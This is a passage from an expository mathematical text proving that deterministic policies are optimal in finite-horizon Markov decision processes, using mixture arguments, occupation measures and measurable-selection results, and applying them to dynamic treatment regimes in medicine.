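- The recursion gives the same number for any two histories of equal length that end in the same state.
- For every ε > 0, some deterministic Markov policy comes within ε of the optimal value at every history, even if no best action exists.
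- If a best action exists at every history, some deterministic Markov policy is exactly optimal from every starting state. Finitely many actions in each state are enough for this.
- With finitely many actions in each state, backward induction computes the optimal values, and any way of breaking ties gives a policy that is optimal at every history.

The file proves that the policies backward induction produces are optimal. It does not prove the converse, that every optimal policy uses only best actions at the histories it reaches, so it does not establish the full description of optimal policies in the previous subsection.

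This proof is short enough for a reader to check the main steps by hand. The formal version is most useful for checking details that a written proof passes over, such as whether each expectation exists and whether the recursion computes the expected total. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used this kind of checking to find and correct mistakes in the textbook's proofs, including one in the correctness proof of a method for infinite-horizon problems.

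A similar effort is under way in Lean, another proof assistant. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* lists the optimality of classes of policies as a goal, but its listed results go only as far as histories, and some of those proofs are incomplete. UNH's *Formalization of Basic Dynamic Programming* (2026), a written plan for the work, already defines randomised history-dependent policies and deterministic Markov ones.

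A program can give wrong results even if the theorem behind it is correct. Schäffeler (2025) points out in the dissertation *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* that many existing tools use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. The verified programs use exact fractions or control the direction of rounding to avoid this problem. In backward induction, rounding can change the chosen action only where the computed action values are close. If every chosen action has a true shortfall of at most ε, the resulting policy loses at most Tε.

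## Randomised policies as mixtures of deterministic ones

A doctor who plans to toss coins during treatment could toss them all before it starts. In the medical example, the doctor may face a decision in five situations: at the start, and after each of the four combinations of first treatment and response. The doctor tosses one coin for each situation, writes down the resulting actions and then follows the list. Each patient's treatment uses only two of the five entries, but the list gives an action for every history, so it is a deterministic policy. Following a randomised policy is therefore the same as choosing a deterministic policy at random. This gives a second proof of the theorem, without the recursion or the optimal value function.

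### Tossing the coins in advance

Let φ be a deterministic policy that takes action φ(h) at history h. If π draws its actions from the distributions dₜ(· | h), then independent draws in advance produce φ with probability

w(φ) = Π dₜ(φ(h) | h),

where the product runs over every history at which π might have to act. These weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Drawing in advance does not change the probability of any complete course of events s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, and so on. The course occurs if the list names a₁ at h₁, a₂ at h₂ and so on, and the world supplies the states. Since the draws are independent of one another, the list contains these entries with probability d₁(a₁ | h₁) × d₂(a₂ | h₂) × …. Its entries for other histories may be anything, so each of those contributes a factor of 1. The draws are also independent of the world, so the transition probabilities pₜ stay the same. The result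 is the same product as when π draws each action at the time of the decision. Averaging the rewards over all courses then gives

v(π, s₁) = Σ w(φ) v(φ, s₁).

Applying the averaging lemma to whole policies instead of actions completes the proof. Some deterministic policy φ with positive weight has a value of at least v(π, s₁). Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, one of them is best, and it does at least as well as every randomised policy.

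For the doctor who tosses a fair coin at every decision, each of the 32 deterministic policies has weight 1/32. The two entries for the treatment not chosen have no effect, so the 32 policies reduce to eight plans, each with weight 1/8. Their success probabilities are:

| First treatment | Always continue | Switch only if no response | Switch only if response | Always switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
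| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The eight plans have an average value of 0.525, which is the value of choosing each action by a fair coin toss. The best plan has a value of 0.72. Biased coins change only the weights in the average. If the doctor starts with B with probability 0.9 and takes the better second-stage action with probability 0.8, the best plan has weight 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The weighted average rises to about 0.643, still below 0.72.

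The proof requires that no entry on the list be used for more than one decision in the same run. If an entry were used twice, the action would be the same both times, whereas two separate tosses could give different actions. A history never recurs within a run because it gets longer at every stage. Remembering the stage is enough to prevent reuse, but a decision maker who forgets even the stage may use the same entry twice.

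The same construction works for a randomised Markov policy. Each list then has one entry for each stage and state, so it is a deterministic Markov policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, credit Feinberg with showing, in a general setting, that every policy is a mixture of deterministic policies and that every Markov policy is a mixture of deterministic Markov policies.

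### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists distinguish two ways for a player to randomise. A behaviour strategy randomises separately at each decision, as a randomised policy does. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play starts, which corresponds to a mixture of policies. Kuhn's theorem, from Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*, states that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that has the same expected payoffs, whatever the payoffs are and whatever the other players do. Perfect recall means that the player always remembers all of their own earlier actions and everything they knew when taking them.

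*Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (Thompson, 1952), a RAND Corporation memorandum, already credits Kuhn with this result. It credits Dalkey with the opposite direction, that every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, with or without perfect recall. Thompson then proves that Kuhn's condition of perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient. If a game lacks perfect recall, for some payoffs a mixed strategy achieves something no behaviour strategy can.

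The mixture proof uses only Dalkey's direction, from separate coin tosses to a random plan, so it does not need perfect recall. It does need the condition about repeated entries, which Kuhn built into the definition of a game. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) explains that Kuhn did not allow a course of play to contain two decision points that a player cannot tell apart.

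To see why the other direction needs memory, suppose a doctor draws one of three plans before treatment:

- with probability 0.5, start with B and switch only if there is no response
- with probability 0.3, start with B and always switch
- with probability 0.2, start with A and always continue.

A doctor who randomises at each decision can reproduce this mixture. The probability of action a at history h must be the total weight of the plans that lead to h and then take a, divided by the total weight of the plans that lead to h. The doctor therefore chooses B first with probability 0.8. If the patient responds to B, the doctor continues it with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and otherwise always switches. Patients on A always continue. The mixture and the randomised decisions both succeed with probability 0.628. A doctor who saw the response but had forgotten the first treatment could not reproduce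 the mixture, because responders to A must continue with probability 1 and responders to B with probability 0.625.

Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved the corresponding result for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. For any random choice of a policy at the start, there is a single policy that randomises its actions along the way and gives every sequence of states and actions the same probability as the initial draw does. An initial draw therefore adds nothing to what randomised policies can achieve.

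Different mixtures can reproduce the same randomised policy. Suppose the doctor starts with A and then, whatever the response, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to continue or switch. Giving weight 1/4 to each of the four plans that start with A reproduces this policy, but so does giving weight 1/2 to "always continue" and 1/2 to "always switch". The two mixtures differ only in how they correlate the action after a response with the action after no response, and no patient reaches both situations. Thompson found the same asymmetry in games, where equivalent mixed strategies can form a continuous family, but two behaviour strategies are equivalent only if they differ solely at decisions that the player never reaches under them.

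### Occupation measures

A mixture over whole policies is hard to work with because the number of policies grows quickly. Mahajan's five-state system, with two actions and five stages, has 2²⁵ deterministic Markov policies, or about 34 million. An occupation measure describes a policy with far fewer numbers. For each stage t, state s and action a, it gives the probability xₜ(s, a) that the system is in state s at stage t and the decision maker takes action a. Mahajan's system needs 50 of these numbers, plus five for the final state.

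Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, set out the equations that these numbers satisfy. If α(s) is the probability of starting in s, then

Σ x₁(s, a) = α(s),

Σ xₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a) xₜ(s, a).

The sums on the left run over actions, and the sum on the right runs over states and actions. In these flow equations, the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. In the medical example, the probabilities of continuing and switching after a response to B must add up to 0.4 times the probability of starting with B. For the coin-tossing doctor, they are 0.1 each, which add up to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

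The expected total reward is a linear function of the same numbers:

v = Σ xₜ(s, a) rₜ(s, a) + the expected terminal reward,

where the sum runs over stages, states and actions. The terminal part is also linear, because it weights each g(s) by the probability of ending in s. Finding the best policy therefore becomes a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the numbers xₜ(s, a), which must satisfy the flow equations and cannot be negative.

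This requires every solution of the flow equations to come from some policy. Mifrani and Noll recover the policy by division:

dₜ(a | s) = xₜ(s, a) / Σ xₜ(s, a′),

where the sum runs over the available actions a′. If the denominator is 0, the policy never reaches s at stage t and may prescribe anything there.

### Removing the history

The same division shows that memory cannot enlarge the set of occupation measures. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) fix a starting state and take any policy π, which may randomise and use the whole history. They define a Markov policy π₀ that takes action a in state s at stage t with the conditional probability that π takes a, given that the system is in s at that stage.

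Induction on the stage t shows that π and π₀ have the same occupation measure. Both policies start in the same state and choose the first action with the same probabilities. If their state-action probabilities agree at stage t, the flow equations give them the same probability of being in each state at stage t + 1. By definition, π₀ chooses each action in each state as often as π does on average, so the state-action probabilities also agree at stage t + 1.

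The new policy may have to randomise even if the old one did not. In the dice game from the previous section, suppose a player stops if the first roll is a 5 or 6. On the second roll, the player keeps a 5 or 6 and rerolls a 1, 2 or 3, but keeps a 4 only if the first roll was a 1. This policy is deterministic but not Markov. A player who reaches the second roll was equally likely to have rolled a 1, 2, 3 or 4 on the first, so the matching Markov policy keeps a 4 on the second roll with probability 1/4. Both policies earn $4.625 on average, slightly less than the optimum of about $4.67.

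Unlike the advance coin tosses, Derman and Strauch's construction preserves only the probability of each state and action at each stage, not the probability of a complete course. Under the original dice policy, a 1 followed by a 4 always ends the game, whereas under the Markov policy it does so only a quarter of the time. The difference doesn't affect an expected sum of rewards, because each reward depends on only one stage. If the game paid the sum of all the numbers rolled, the two policies would have the same expected payoff but different variances.

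Derman and Strauch were interested in long-run averages over an unlimited number of stages, particularly under constraints. Earlier examples had shown that policies that use the same rule at every stage cannot always match what history-dependent policies achieve. Their theorem shows that policies can match it if the rule is allowed to vary with the stage.

### Why the corners are deterministic

The solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a flat-sided region with finitely many corners. A corner, or extreme point, is a point that is not a weighted average of two others in the region. A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at some corner. To complete the geometric proof, we need to show that the corners are the occupation measures of the deterministic Markov policies.

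Suppose a Markov policy reaches state s at stage t with positive probability and randomises there. For each action a it might take, consider the policy that always takes a at that stage and state and otherwise follows the original. Since the system is at stage t only once, the original policy's occupation measure is the average of the new policies' measures, weighted by the original action probabilities. The new measures differ because the policies use different actions in s at stage t, so the original measure is not a corner. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, call this kind of decomposition "splitting" a policy and study when it is possible in more general models.

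Conversely, suppose the occupation measure x of a deterministic Markov policy is an average of two others, y and z, both with positive weight. Wherever x is 0, y and z must also be 0, because neither can be negative. The policies behind y and z must therefore take the same action as the original policy in every state they reach. All three start from the same distribution, so the flow equations give them the same probabilities at each stage in turn. Hence y and z both equal x, and x is a corner. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves a version of this half for general state spaces. The "cemetery" is a state that the system never leaves.

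Mifrani and Noll reach the same conclusion by counting. A corner of such a region has at most as many non-zero coordinates as there are equations. If every policy reaches every state at every stage, there is one equation for each pair of stage and state, and each pair needs at least one action with positive probability, so each has exactly one. The number of corners then equals the number of deterministic Markov policies. If policies can avoid some states, several may share a corner, because an occupation measure does not depend on choices in states that the policy never reaches. The medical example has 32 deterministic policies but only eight corners, which are the eight plans in the table. At the best corner, the doctor starts with B with probability 1, sees a response and continues with probability 0.4, and sees no response and switches with probability 0.6.

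Derman and Strauch's construction replaces an arbitrary policy with a Markov policy that has the same occupation measure, and some corner has at least as high a value as that Markov policy. A deterministic Markov policy is therefore optimal from the start.

If the aim is only to match a policy's expected reward, a mixture of very few deterministic policies is enough. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau consider d different rewards and show that, for any policy, some mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies has the same d expected totals. Their model has no fixed horizon but requires the process to end in a uniformly controlled way. It covers finite-horizon problems if the stage is part of the state. With one reward, two policies are enough. For example, starting with A and always continuing has value 0.50, while starting with B and always continuing has value 0.54. The doctor never switches under either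 plan, but choosing the first with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8 gives 0.525, the same value as tossing coins at every decision.

### Comparing the two proofs

Backward induction applies the averaging lemma at every history and produces a policy that is optimal from all of them. The mixture argument applies the lemma once, to values from the given start. In the medical example, four policies have value 0.72 from the start, and the mixture argument gives no way to tell which of them is optimal from every history. Repeating the argument with each history as a new start would give a good policy for each history, but combining these policies into one requires working backwards through the stages.

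Backward induction is also efficient, whereas the mixture argument alone leads only to a search through all deterministic policies. The linear programme avoids that search. Mifrani and Noll cite Puterman's view that it can also include resource limits directly, and that standard methods show how sensitive its solution is to changes in the rewards. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* likewise recommends linear programming for problems with many side constraints, which dynamic programming handles poorly.

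The mixture argument works for the expected value of any score computed from the full history of states and actions, even if the score cannot be split into a current reward and later rewards. Backward induction can also handle such a score by assigning all of it at the final stage, but the state may then have to include the whole history. The mixture argument also covers some objectives that are not expectations, provided that a mixture never scores higher than the best policy in it. One example is the mean minus a positive multiple of the variance, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the variances of its components.

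The argument also works for restricted classes of policies, as long as fixing the coin tosses in advance always gives a policy in the same class. Suppose the doctor sees the response but not the first treatment. Only eight of the 32 deterministic policies are then available, but they include one for each plan in the table, so the best value is still 0.72 and randomising cannot raise it. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) applies the argument to teams whose members observe different things. It writes each randomised team policy as a mixture of deterministic ones and concludes that deterministic policies are optimal. However, a mixture of deterministic team policies may not be a randomised team policy, because members who cannot share what they know may be unable to reproduce a joint random draw by tossing separate coins.

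A limit on the average number of switches does not meet this condition. A clinic can stay within the limit by randomising, even though some deterministic policies in the corresponding mixture exceed it.

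## Infinite action and state sets

The proofs so far rely on finite sets of states and actions, but many real decisions involve infinite ones. A dose can be any amount within a range, and a blood test can return any number. This causes two problems. First, there may be no best action. Second, even if every history has a best action, a policy that picks one at each of uncountably many histories may be too irregular for its expected reward to be defined. Neither problem gives randomised policies an advantage over deterministic ones.

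### When no action is best

Suppose action n earns 1 − 1/n for each positive integer n. No action is best, because action n + 1 always earns more than action n. But for any randomised choice, the stronger averaging lemma shows that some single action earns at least as much as that choice's expected reward.

The same holds for whole policies if rewards are bounded and the states are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, points out that expectations over the next state are then sums, so they are well defined however irregular the policy is. As in the finite case, for any randomised policy and starting state, the decision maker can replace the random choices stage by stage with single actions that do at least as well. Working forwards from the first stage keeps the number of possible histories countable.

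Randomised and deterministic policies therefore have the same supremum, and if some randomised policy attains it, some deterministic policy does too. If no policy attains it, the usual substitute is an ε-optimal policy, which comes within ε of the supremum at every history:

v(π, h) ≥ V(h) − ε.

Here V satisfies the same recursion as before, with a supremum in place of the maximum. Every history h has an action whose shortfall is at most ε/T, because V(h) is the supremum of the action values at h. By the earlier bound on total shortfalls, a deterministic policy that always takes such actions loses at most T × ε/T = ε. Bertsekas proves this by induction from the last stage, showing that the loss with k stages left is at most kε/T.

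This bound can be exact. Suppose action n earns a reward of 1 − 1/n at each of five stages, and the decision maker accepts a total loss of 0.05. Choosing action 100 every time loses 0.01 per stage and 0.05 in total, while choosing action 20 loses 0.05 per stage and 0.25 in total.

The argument requires finite expectations, which bounded rewards guarantee. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a two-stage example in which the recursion fails because an expectation is infinite. The first stage costs k dollars with probability proportional to 1/k², so its expected cost is infinite. At the second stage, the decision maker, who has not observed this cost, names any amount of money and receives it. Under any deterministic policy this amount is finite and cannot offset the infinite expected cost, so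 the expected total is minus infinity. But the recursion gives the second stage a value of plus infinity. Subtracting any k leaves that value unchanged, so the recursion gives the whole problem a value of plus infinity too.

### Conditions that guarantee a best action

A finite action set always contains a best action. For problems with countably many states, Puterman's textbook gives standard conditions that guarantee a best action even when the action sets are infinite: compact action sets, bounded rewards that are upper semicontinuous in the action, and transition probabilities that are continuous in the action.

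A set of actions is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to an action in the set. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at the limit of a sequence is never below the limit of its values along the sequence, which means it can jump up at a point but not down.

Some sequence of actions at h has values Q(h, a) that approach the supremum. Because the set of allowed actions is compact, a subsequence converges to an allowed action. Because Q is upper semicontinuous, the value of that action is at least the supremum, and therefore equal to it, so the action is optimal. Q includes the expected value of later stages as well as the immediate reward, so the transitions must also be continuous.

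Bounded rewards ensure that expected later value does not suddenly drop at the limit. Suppose the actions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Action 1/n leads to state n with probability 1/n and otherwise to state 0, and action 0 always leads to state 0. The terminal reward is n − 1 in state n and 0 in state 0. The action set is compact, and as the actions approach 0, the probability of reaching any particular state other than 0 falls to 0, as continuity requires. Action 1/n has an expected reward of (n − 1)/n = 1 − 1/n, while action 0 has an expected reward of 0. There is again no best action, even though only the bound on rewards is missing.

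With a continuum of states, "continuous transitions" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose a between 0.5 and 2, and the level of the drug in the patient's blood becomes exactly a. The benefit equals the level when the level is below 1, but at 1 or above the drug is toxic and the benefit is 0. Doses just below 1 bring the benefit as close to 1 as the doctor likes, but no dose is best.

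There are two ways to restore a best dose. One is to make the drug toxic only *above* 1, so that a dose of 1 gives the full benefit of 1. The other is to leave the benefit unchanged but make the dosing imprecise. If the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9a and a, the expected benefit is 0.95a for doses a up to 1 and falls for larger ones. A dose of 1 is then best, with an expected benefit of 0.95, because the level has zero probability of being exactly 1.

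*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) gives two sets of conditions that correspond to these remedies. One requires rewards that are upper semicontinuous in the state and action together, and transitions that are weakly continuous, meaning that the expectation of any bounded continuous function of the next state changes continuously. The exact dose satisfies this condition on transitions. The other set requires rewards to be upper semicontinuous only in the action, but its transitions must be setwise continuous, meaning that the probability of every measurable set of next states changes continuously. The imprecise dose satisfies setwise continuity, but the exact dose does not, because the probability of a level of exactly 1 jumps from 0 to 1 as the dose reaches 1.

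Under weak continuity, the sets of permitted actions also matter, because the optimal value must remain upper semicontinuous from one stage to the next. If a good action were available at every level below 1 but not at 1, the value would drop at 1, just as the toxic benefit did. In *The Optimal Reward Operator in Special Classes of Dynamic Programming Problems*, Freedman (1974) therefore assumes a compact set of states, a closed constraint set and an upper semicontinuous reward, and obtains an optimal policy for any finite number of moves. With an open constraint set and a lower semicontinuous reward, Freedman obtains only ε-optimal policies. For example, if the permitted actions are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and action a earns a, no action is optimal because a larger one is always available.

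An optimal action can exist even when the action set is unbounded. Shreve and Bertsekas cover a controller who can apply a force of any size, at a cost that grows with the square of the force. A large enough force adds more cost than it could save, so the controller can ignore such forces and treat the remaining choices as a compact set.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2011), in *Theory of Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, allow general state and action spaces and use a "structure assumption" to prove that backward induction works and an optimal policy exists. Shreve and Bertsekas's version of this approach separates the requirements for the recursion from those for the policy. The recursion requires a class of functions that contains the final reward, and each step must map functions in this class to functions in the same class. The policy requires that the permitted decision rules include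 one that attains the maximum wherever a maximum exists. Upper semicontinuous functions and suitably regular rules meet these requirements under the conditions above. Both requirements are hard to meet without continuity.

### Choosing across a continuum of histories

Suppose the state is drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and two actions are equally good in every state. Any rule then picks a best action everywhere. But some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no well-defined length. If a rule takes the first action exactly on such a set, the probability of taking that action is undefined, and so is the distribution of the next state.

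The standard solution is to allow only measurable rules. The Borel sets are those built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A numerical function is Borel measurable if, for every number c, the set of points where it exceeds c is Borel. A measurable selection is a measurable rule that picks one suitable action at every history. In the example, always taking the first action is a measurable selection.

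With finitely many actions, the decision maker can number them and take the lowest-numbered best one. This rule is Borel measurable if the action values are, because it only compares finitely many of them. With countably many actions there may be no best one, but taking the lowest-numbered action whose value is within ε/T of the supremum is also a measurable rule.

With a continuum of actions, the optimal value may not be Borel measurable even when the reward is. Consider a one-stage problem in which the state s and the action a are both numbers between 0 and 1. Let B be a Borel set of pairs (s, a), and let the reward be 1 if the pair is in B and 0 otherwise. The optimal value V(s) is then 1 if some action puts the pair in B and 0 otherwise, so V is 1 exactly on the projection of B onto the state axis. Bertsekas notes that some Borel sets in the unit square have projections that are not Borel.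 For such a B, V is not Borel measurable.

Even when the value function V is constant, there may be no near-optimal deterministic Borel rule. Some Borel sets B of state-action pairs project onto the whole state space, yet no Borel function picks an action from B in every state. Blackwell and Dubins (1975), in *On Existence and Non-Existence of Proper, Regular, Conditional Distributions*, say that the "Borel-measurable axiom of choice is false". If the reward is 1 on such a B and 0 elsewhere, every state has a best action and V is 1 everywhere. But every deterministic Borel rule earns 0 in at least one state, so none is ε-optimal for ε below 1. Shreve and Bertsekas credit Blackwell with a 1965 example of both failures in a finite-horizon problem.

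These examples need uncountably many actions as well as uncountably many states. With countably many actions and finitely many stages, each step of the recursion takes a supremum of countably many Borel functions, which is again Borel. This argument fails when the horizon is unlimited. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* describes an example of Strauch's in which the actions are the positive integers, every transition is deterministic and every cost is 0 or 1, yet the optimal cost over an unlimited number of stages is not Borel measurable.

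### Removing the coins from a given policy

Comparing randomised and deterministic policies doesn't require the optimal value function, so it can avoid these problems. The main tool is Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski's 1963 selection theorem. Let B be a Borel set of pairs (h, a), where h is a history and a is an action. If some randomised Borel rule gives positive probability, at every history h, to the set of actions a with (h, a) in B, then some deterministic Borel rule picks an action from that set at every history.

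We apply it to any randomised Borel policy with bounded rewards, starting at the last stage. Let u(h, a) be the expected remaining reward from action a, and let m(h) be the average of u(h, a) under the policy's randomised rule. Let B be the set of pairs (h, a) for which a is permitted and u(h, a) ≥ m(h). B is a Borel set because u and m are expectations of Borel functions.

The randomised rule must give B positive probability at every history, because the values of the actions it might choose cannot all be below their average. By the theorem, there is a deterministic Borel rule f with u(h, f(h)) ≥ m(h) at every history. The decision maker adopts f at the last stage, then repeats the argument at the stage before, with u now including the expected reward from using f at the last stage.

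After T steps, the policy is deterministic, Borel measurable and at least as good as the original from every history. The argument does not assume compactness, continuity or the existence of a best action. It can also preserve the Markov property. If the original rules depend only on the stage and the state, so do u and m, and the new rules can too.

The theorem also shows that if B contains no deterministic Borel rule, then every randomised Borel rule, like every deterministic one, has expected reward 0 in some state. A randomised Borel rule with positive expected reward in every state would give B positive probability in every state, and by the theorem B would then contain a deterministic Borel rule.

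A problem may have no Borel policy. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* lists several conditions that prevent this when the set of permitted pairs is Borel. For example, it is enough for each state to have only countably many permitted actions, or for each state's permitted actions to include a non-empty open set.

### Larger classes of policies

A decision maker may want a policy that is nearly optimal from every state, but sometimes no Borel policy is. According to Shreve and Bertsekas, early work by Blackwell and Strauch established the weaker result that, for any known distribution of the starting state, some Borel policy is within ε of the optimum except on a set of starting states with probability zero. Shreve and Bertsekas found this unsatisfactory in practice because the distribution may be unknown or may change each time the system runs, and a new distribution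 requires a new policy.

The alternative is to allow more policies. Analytic sets are the projections of Borel sets, and the projection of an analytic set is also analytic. They suit dynamic programming because each maximisation over actions involves a projection. In *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin (1974) considered rewards for which the set of points where the reward exceeds any given number is analytic. They proved that the optimal reward over n moves has the same property and that the recursion computes it. They also showed that, for every ε > 0, there is an ε-optimal strategy measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets.

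Shreve and Bertsekas construct such a strategy by dividing the possible values into bands. With ε = 0.1, one band contains the values above 0.3 and at most 0.4. Every state where V lies in this band has an action worth more than 0.3. The pairs (s, a) with an action value above 0.3 form an analytic set, so by a theorem of Jankov and von Neumann, there is a measurable rule that picks such an action in every state that has one. Using this rule in that band, and a similar rule in every other band, loses less than 0.1 in every state.

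This method gives nearly best actions. To find an exactly best action where one exists, Shreve and Bertsekas's proof first computes V(s) and then applies a second rule that picks an action with that value. Both rules are measurable in Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin's sense, but their composition may not be.

Shreve and Bertsekas therefore allow all universally measurable policies. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. Every analytic set is universally measurable, so the expectations still exist. The composition of two universally measurable rules is also universally measurable, so exact selection works too.

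Bertsekas's finite-horizon result covers randomised policies. It assumes that the transitions are Borel measurable, the rewards are of the analytic kind and bounded above or below, and the optimal values are less than +∞. Under these assumptions, the recursion gives the supremum over all universally measurable policies, and for every ε > 0 some deterministic Markov policy is ε-optimal from every state. If there is a best action at every stage and state, some deterministic Markov policy is exactly optimal.

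The expected reward of a non-measurable policy may not exist, so whether such a policy can do better than measurable ones depends on how one scores it. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* studies a model of Strauch's and scores non-measurable policies by the lower integral, which is the highest expectation of any measurable function that never exceeds the policy's return. Under this scoring, a player loses nothing by using only measurable policies.

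*On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (Yu, 2022) extends the mixture proof to a continuum of histories by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each stage, instead of tossing a separate coin in advance for every history. A fixed rule then turns the history and that stage's number into an action. One number per stage is enough because only one history occurs at each stage. Once the numbers are known, the policy is deterministic, so every randomised universally measurable policy is a mixture of deterministic ones.

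For any given starting state, some draw of the random numbers does at least as well as the average, but different starting states may need different draws. For infinite-horizon problems, *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) used Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski's theorem to obtain a single deterministic policy that was nearly optimal from almost every starting state. It left open whether a different selection theorem could remove the exceptions. Yu removed them for the same criteria by a different method. For each starting state, Yu considered the probability distributions over entire sequences of states and actions that deterministic policies can produce, and selected a nearly optimal one. Together, these selections form one deterministic policy whose decisions may depend on the starting state.

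## Deterministic rules in dynamic treatment regimes

Most clinical studies avoid these measurability problems, because doctors choose from a short list of treatments even when a patient's test results can take any value. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the success probabilities, so statisticians have to estimate the best policy, called an optimal dynamic treatment regime, from the records of past patients. The standard methods search only among deterministic regimes, and the theorem justifies this.

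### Treatments, covariates and potential outcomes

Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, takes an example from Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children at risk. Each semester, a family counsellor filled in a questionnaire about parenting and family functioning, where a lower total meant greater need. Families with a total of 8 or less were due 16 home visits the next semester, those with 9 to 16 were due 8, and the rest 4. The staff did not want to give every family 16 visits, partly because too many might make families dependent.

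At each stage t, a clinic records covariates sₜ, such as symptoms and test results, and then gives a treatment aₜ. After the last stage it records an outcome Y, with larger values being better. In terms of the earlier model, Y is a terminal reward and all other rewards are zero. Y may still summarise the whole course of treatment. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) mentions a study of blood-thinning drugs whose outcome was the proportion of time that a measure of clotting speed stayed within its target range. Since the outcome may depend on anything that happened earlier, the state at stage t is the entire history hₜ, so the result that a Markov policy is enough does not simplify the problem here.

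The value of a regime is what the average outcome would be if the whole population followed it. Most patients received treatments other than those the regime would assign, so statisticians define this average with potential outcomes. Y(a₁, a₂) is the outcome a patient would have after treatments a₁ and a₂, whether or not they receive them. In the medical example, each patient has two potential responses, one to each first treatment, and four potential outcomes, one for each sequence of two treatments. The records contain only one response and one outcome per patient.

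A deterministic regime d picks out one potential outcome for each patient. If the doctor starts with B and switches to A only when the patient does not respond, the outcome is Y(B, B) for patients who would respond to B and Y(B, A) for everyone else.

### Random, deterministic and feasible regimes

Random and deterministic regimes are the medical names for randomised and deterministic policies. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines each rule as "a deterministic function" of the patient's covariates and earlier treatments. Murphy also considers only deterministic rules, as do Schulte and colleagues. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (Dawid and Didelez, 2010) includes random strategies for generality, but notes that there is always a non-randomised optimal strategy.

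Schulte and colleagues give each history its own set of permitted treatments, because some treatments may be unethical or impossible for some patients. The data also limit which regimes an analyst can consider. Let bₜ(a | h) be the probability that doctors in the data give treatment a after history h. A regime is feasible if, at every history it can reach, it uses only treatments for which bₜ(a | h) is positive. Schulte and colleagues take the term "feasible" from James Robins and describe the feasible regimes as the largest class that can be considered with the data at hand.

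The best feasible regime may be worse than the best regime overall. Suppose the records come from a hospital that always switches patients who respond to B. The records then contain no data on continuing B after a response, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Feasible regimes that start with B succeed with probability at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. The best feasible regime therefore starts with A and has a value of 0.60, whereas the true optimum is 0.72.

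### Removing the coins without leaving the data

For feasible regimes, comparing random and deterministic rules also requires showing that removing the randomisation leaves a regime that the data cover. The earlier proofs did not need this step.

With two stages, the probability of a complete course of treatment under a regime is

f₁(s₁) × d₁(a₁ | h₁) × f₂(s₂ | h₁, a₁) × d₂(a₂ | h₂) × f₃(y | h₂, a₂),

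and more stages add more pairs of factors. The f factors describe how patients respond, and the d factors describe how the regime assigns treatments. This is the product from the general model, with the full history as the state, so the backward induction proof applies.

The backward substitution described earlier turns any feasible regime with a finite value into a deterministic regime that is at least as good. The new regime gives only treatments that the original could have given.

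The new regime is also feasible. It can reach only histories that the original could reach, and at each of these histories, doctors in the data sometimes gave the treatment that the new regime prescribes, because the original was feasible.

Feasible random regimes and feasible deterministic ones therefore have the same supremum, and with finitely many treatments, some deterministic regime attains it.

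Murphy proves a closely related theorem for countably many treatments, assuming that the expected size of the outcome is bounded across all histories and treatments. The highest value among feasible deterministic regimes can be computed by a recursion that considers, at each history, only treatments that occur in the data. If no treatment is best, Murphy chooses the lowest-numbered near-best one, as in the previous section. Murphy does not consider random regimes, but the averaging lemma extends the theorem to them.

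Unlike a limited supply of some treatment, feasibility restricts each history separately, so it causes no trouble for backward induction.

### What the causal assumptions are for

The proof takes the f factors as given, and an analyst who has only records must estimate them. Three assumptions make this possible:

- Consistency: the covariates and outcome in a patient's record are the potential ones for the treatments the patient received.
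- Sequential randomisation: among patients with the same recorded history, the treatment that doctors give is independent of the potential outcomes.
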